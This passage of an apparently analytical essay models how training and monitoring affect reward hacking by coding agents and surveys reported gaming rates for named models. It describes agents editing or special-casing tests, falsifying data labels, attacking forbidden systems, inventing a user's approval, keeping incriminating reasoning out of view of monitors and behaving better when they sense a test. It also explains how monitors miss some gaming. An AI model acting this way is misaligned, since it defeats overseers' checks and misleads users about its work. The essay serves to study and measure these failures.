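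However, copies of the same model may fail together. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that a change to a popular software library makes the agent special-case 10,000 tasks in one day, and that it never special-cases otherwise. The expected count is again ten, but the chance of any special-casing is now 0.1 percent instead of nearly 100 percent. If the change happens, reviewers face 10,000 cases at once, and a reviewer based on the same model might miss them all for the same reason.

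Correlation between failures doesn't change the expected harm if each failure does the same damage regardless of the others. It raises the expected harm when many failures happen at once and overwhelm the people who repair them. It also weakens the evidence from testing, because 30 million clean trials before the library changes are almost no evidence of what happens afterwards.

The effort needed to find rare failures can be a reason to tolerate some of them. Jones and colleagues point out that deliberate searches for bad behaviour can find examples too rare ever to occur in use, while missing others that do occur. OpenAI uses its deployment simulation for relatively common problems and considers targeted tests necessary for rare, severe ones. For the coding agent, this would mean accepting a small rate of special-casing in code that people review, and testing much more heavily wherever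 the agent can change a critical system without review.

### Training on deployment data

Continued training during deployment could lower the rate of special-casing. With ηΔ = 0.1, an agent trained on t = 100,000 episodes special-cases about 500 times in the next N = 10 million if its weights stay fixed. If training continues after every episode with the same reward, the expected number is about 5 log(1 + N/t), or 23.

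This calculation assumes that deployment data contain a reliable penalty for special-casing. Suppose instead that passing the tests earns a reward of 1, unless a monitor detects special-casing and sets the reward to 0. If the monitor catches a fraction c of the cases, special-casing earns 1 − c on average. Honest work earns s on average, where s is the probability that an honest attempt passes. Continued training therefore reduces special-casing only if s is greater than 1 − c. If 20 percent of honest attempts at a task pass, the monitor must catch more than 80 percent of special-cased solutions.

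If the monitor catches only 30 percent of special-casing, special-casing earns 0.5 more than honest work on that task. Training reinforces it slowly while it is rare. With a step size of 0.1, special-casing needs about 10 million updates on such tasks to rise from a probability of one in a million to 50 percent. Starting from one in a thousand, it needs only about 10,000. An agent whose rate of special-casing varies across prompts could therefore begin special-casing regularly on its riskiest prompts long before its average rate changed much.

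A falling rate of detected gaming wouldn't show that continued training was working. Suppose the agent has two ways to special-case, each with its own logits, and the monitor detects only one. Training would push the measured rate toward zero by making the detected method rarer, while the other method stayed as common or became more so. A developer would need an independent check, such as reviewing in detail a random sample of the solutions the monitor had approved.

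Deployment can also supply examples that training alone would rarely produce. Zhao and colleagues' second model needs bad outputs to learn from, and ten confirmed cases from 10 million episodes might give it a starting point. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability during deployment as a warning of how close a model is to an unwanted behaviour. For the coding agent, a rise in that value could be an early sign that training is reinforcing special-casing on the riskiest prompts, but only for forms of special-casing that the developer can recognize.

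## Gaming rates reported for released models

Published gaming rates for recent models range from more than half of attempts to fewer than one in 10,000. Much of that spread comes from differences in the tasks and in what testers count as gaming. To compare a rate with a residual probability, you need to know how many attempts it covers, how the tester identified gaming, and whether the tasks were ordinary work or chosen to provoke gaming.

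### Tests that provoke gaming

Some of the highest rates come from tasks with no honest way to succeed. ImpossibleBench, which *Truthgate* (2026) describes and partly reuses, alters programming problems so that no legitimate program can pass the tests. Frontier models often pass anyway, for instance by editing the tests, special-casing them or redefining the comparison operator. Every pass involves gaming, so successful gaming is easy to detect, but the pass rate leaves out failed attempts.

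Anthropic also gives its models impossible coding tasks, with and without an instruction not to hack. The rates below come from two secondhand accounts of its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with its models. *Reward Hacking* covers Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, and All Things How covers Opus 4.7.

| Model | Without the prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
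| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45.0% | 12.5% |

All the rates are multiples of 2.5 percent, which suggests 40 trials per condition or a multiple of 40. If there were 40, Mythos Preview gamed 15 trials without the prompt and Opus 4.6 gamed 18, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The drop in Opus 4.7's count from 18 to 5 with the prompt is unlikely to be due to chance.

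*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes an independent evaluation on 20 tasks. Each task had five tests, one of which contradicted the written specification. An episode counted as cheating if the agent edited the test file, or if its solution passed the contradictory test after the researchers restored the original tests. The 600 episodes included only 20 per model in each of six conditions, so a model that never cheated in one condition could still have a true cheating rate there of up to 14 percent.

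OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on tasks chosen to be difficult or to tempt the model. In one test, which used only the hardest problems, the models tried to break into a target system to retrieve a secret string. OpenAI planted a second copy of the string in nearby infrastructure that was off limits. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden copy in 55.4 percent of attempts and Astra in none. OpenAI's launch post gives Sol's rate as 48 percent on what appears to be the same test, perhaps at different effort settings.

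Two outside groups also tested Astra. The UK AI Security Institute simulated difficult security exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs (12 percent). When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it attacked them in 2 of 500. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. When the prompt explained how false labels would cause harm, Astra falsified none in 20,000 runs.

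A tracker by the security company Gray Swan compares more developers. Its reward-hacking rates over 25 scenarios were 0.8 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. One failure in 25 would be 4 percent, so the 0.8 percent figure must average repeated runs or partial scores.

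Opus 5.5 has had limited outside testing of this kind. METR (2026), which evaluates frontier models, tested it in September but did not try to assess its alignment. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports the best scores yet on Anthropic's own behavioural audit. It also mentions new tests that use impossible tasks, but says these tests still have limits.

### Tests of skill and ordinary work

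METR encountered gaming while measuring the length of tasks that models can complete, using a suite of over 100 coding tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR (2026) reported in June that Sol's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software, but it did not give a percentage.

METR's definition of cheating covers exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies the task forbids. Sol, for example, put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's hidden tests. When METR counted cheating as failure, it estimated that Sol could complete tasks of about 11 hours half the time. The estimate rose above 270 hours when cheating counted as success. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several long tasks, which implies that Sol cheated in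 every attempt METR had on them.

In the largest comparison on ordinary work, OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given its coding agent, Codex, and had Sol and Astra each redo the last turn with simulated tools. A language model then read each model's reasoning and graded any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Grade 3 covers acts that a user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Low grades often involve overstated confidence or false claims of success.

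| Flags per task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Grade 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% |
| Grade 3 or above | 0.135% (73 tasks) | 0.063% (34 tasks) |

The difference between 73 and 34 is too large to be due to chance. But the grades cover other misbehaviour as well as reward hacking, such as using credentials without permission, so neither row measures reward hacking alone. Williams and colleagues counted a narrower form of reward hacking after a model's release and found it in 0.035 percent of turns.

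Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the model worked around restrictions in fewer than 0.01 percent of completions in monitored internal traffic, which includes both real work and evaluations. In one case, Fable 5.1 satisfied a check that required the user's approval by inventing a quotation from the user. A completion is a single response, and an agent may produce hundreds in one session. If 0.01 percent of completions contained a case and the cases were independent, about 2 percent of sessions with 200 completions would contain at least one.

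The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reports that Anthropic also reviewed its past security evaluations and found that Claude models had reached real organizations' systems in three incidents across 141,006 runs. That is about one incident per 47,000 runs, counting any in which the agent had no way to reach outside systems.

A model can therefore have a low average rate of gaming on ordinary work and still game often when it has the chance. If one Codex task in 500 had an obstacle the agent could get around, and the agent did so a third of the time, the average would be 0.067 percent, about the same as Astra's rate of serious flags.

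### What the detectors miss

Astra may have been flagged less often than Sol partly because the monitor missed more of its misbehaviour. The Codex monitor judged the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. If the monitor caught 90 percent of Sol's serious cases but only 42 percent of Astra's, the two models would produce the reported counts while misbehaving equally often. Such a large drop in detection is unlikely for conspicuous acts, since OpenAI expects monitors to recognize many destructive actions without seeing the reasoning. It is more plausible for subtle ones, such as deliberately doing poor work.

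Models may also behave better when they recognize a test. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 percent of the simulated Codex tasks, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol. The gap in serious flags between the two models was almost the same without the tasks where either showed this awareness. In Apollo's tests, Astra's rate of test awareness was 50.6 percent at maximum effort, and Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

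Detectors can also flag behaviour that is not gaming. OpenAI's monitor has assigned grade 4, the grade for misbehaviour that is part of a broader plan, only by mistake or in artificial tests. In *SpecBench*, ordinary bugs can widen the gap between visible and held-out test results. Zhao and colleagues found failures ranging from features that did not work together to a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorized the test inputs.

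Definitions and figures change between documents. OpenAI now tracks 11 categories of misbehaviour instead of 6, so its totals are hard to compare with older ones. Anthropic corrected the Claude 4 system card's figures for impossible coding tasks more than three months after the card's release.

Developers also control much of what outsiders learn. OpenAI had to approve METR's report on Sol before publication. METR understood the review as a check for confidential information and did not change its conclusions, but it acknowledged that OpenAI could have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information. Anthropic mentions two more observations by outside partners that it could not describe without the partners' permission.

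### Comparing the rates with a residual probability

As a rough guide, the table uses the two-action calculation to show how many updates it would take to reach some of these rates from even odds, with exact gradients and a product of step size and reward gap of 0.1.

| Reported rate | Updates needed |
|---|---|
| 45% (Opus 4.7, impossible coding tasks) | 4 |
| 12% (Astra, simulated security exercises) | 56 |
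| 4.1% (Opus 5.5, Gray Swan's scenarios) | about 150 |
| 0.17% (Astra, falsified labels) | about 3,000 |
| 0.063% (Astra, serious flags in Codex) | about 8,000 |

These are not estimates of how the models were trained, because real training uses other optimizers, shared weights and unknown rewards. But under any plausible settings, the high rates are hard to explain as probability left over from penalization. For 45 percent to remain after 100,000 updates, the product of step size and reward gap would have to be about 0.000004, which is practically no penalty. A rate of several percent is also too high to be what remains after long, effective penalization on similar inputs.

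The words "similar inputs" matter because a model could have a gaming rate of 4 percent on unusual scenarios and a very low rate on common ones, as with the rare task type in the earlier example.

The rates also vary too much with the wording of the prompt to represent a fixed floor. Clarifying the scope cut Astra's attacks on outside projects from 12 percent to 0.4 percent. This variation doesn't rule out a residue, because a softmax policy can have a different residual probability for every prompt. But it fits at least as well with a model that has learned to follow explicit prohibitions and treат anything else as allowed. OpenAI similarly attributes misbehaviour in coding to overeagerness and to reading instructions too permissively.

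From Sol to Astra, minor Codex flags fell by a factor of 1.4, serious ones by 2.1 and falsified labels by about 200. In the simplest version of the residue account, Astra received more of the same training as Sol, every kind of misbehaviour was already in its 1/t tail, and each got an equal share of the extra training. All the rates would then have fallen by the same factor. The comparison is evidence against only this version, because training may have covered some behaviours much better than others, and the detectors differ.

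### Other explanations for persistent gaming

Anthropic reported that some computer-use environments inadvertently rewarded Mythos 5.1 for guessing credentials during training, and that related gaming then appeared in environments that were not part of training. Anthropic removed the faulty environments from later runs. In an experiment by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), a model with prior knowledge of reward hacks learned to use them when trained on coding environments from Anthropic's production runs.

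In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested models in an environment that could not leak the answers. Nearly every model still tried to find them, searching the project's history, its stored objects and then the whole file system. Gui thinks the models learned this shortcut from rewards in training environments that did leak answers. The searches are consistent with that view, but he did not observe the training.

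Training could not penalize gaming that the monitor missed. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was overt enough to catch, but warned that a future model caught misbehaving less often might have learned to evade detection.

*Training never penalized gaming in that setting.* A penalty for editing tests on solvable tasks may not carry over to impossible ones, where honest failure may earn no reward. This could explain why the attempts in Gui's study were concentrated on the hardest problems. *EvilGenie* found that gaming fell as Anthropic's reasoning models became more capable, but could not rule out that it had moved to harder tasks.

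Penalizing cheating on some tasks sometimes reduces it on others. Astra made no attacks in the test with the planted copy. OpenAI says its training penalized cheating on other tasks but included no environments built to target that test. In another test, which OpenAI built after training, the models ran into barriers such as access errors. Astra tried to get around them in 19 percent of attempts and Sol in 64 percent.

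*The behaviour began so common that training had not finished reducing it.* In the two-action case, the behaviour's probability falls from 45 to 10 percent in only about 60 updates at the yardstick's settings. Under this explanation, a high rate would mean that effective training was very short, or that the policy was stuck on a plateau because honest behaviour started out rare.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

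A developer could run the same test on saved copies of a model from different stages of training, compare trained and new kinds of task, and look up the rewards that gamed episodes received. The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Rate as training continues | Rate on new kinds of task | Reward for gaming compared with honest work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residue of a penalty | falls ever more slowly | often higher | lower |
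| Rewarded | rises or stays high | may rise too | higher |
| Undetected | only detected forms fall | undetected forms persist | equal or higher |
| Not penalized in that setting | falls only where training applies the penalty | high | lower only where the penalty applies |
| Training unfinished | still falling quickly, or flat on a plateau | similar or higher | lower |

The rewards are the most informative of these, because a falling rate could also come from gaming that had become harder to detect.

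No developer is known to have published all three for a penalized form of gaming in a released model. The Astra system card comes closest to providing a curve over training. It plots *oversight gaming*, in which a model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored and this affects its behaviour in a way that undermines the test. But the plot covers only attempts that OpenAI had graded as aligned, and the share of such attempts changed during training. It also captures oversight gaming only when the model puts the reasoning into words. The card separately reports a slight rise during training in how often the model reasoned about grading at all, with differences between datasets.

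Anthropic's finding about guessed credentials compares training environments with others, but training rewarded the behaviour in question. Anthropic's system card also reports that Mythos 5.1 "successfully cheats" in training environments at or near the lowest rates of any recent model. If a successful cheat is one that earned the reward, training reinforced these cases, so their low rate is little evidence of how fast penalized gaming declines.

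Anthropic and OpenAI have some of the records needed to compare the rewards for gaming with the rewards for honest attempts at the same tasks. Anthropic screened training episodes for reward hacking, and OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's tool use, including in training runs. Each company could look up the rewards received by the episodes that reviewers identify as gaming.
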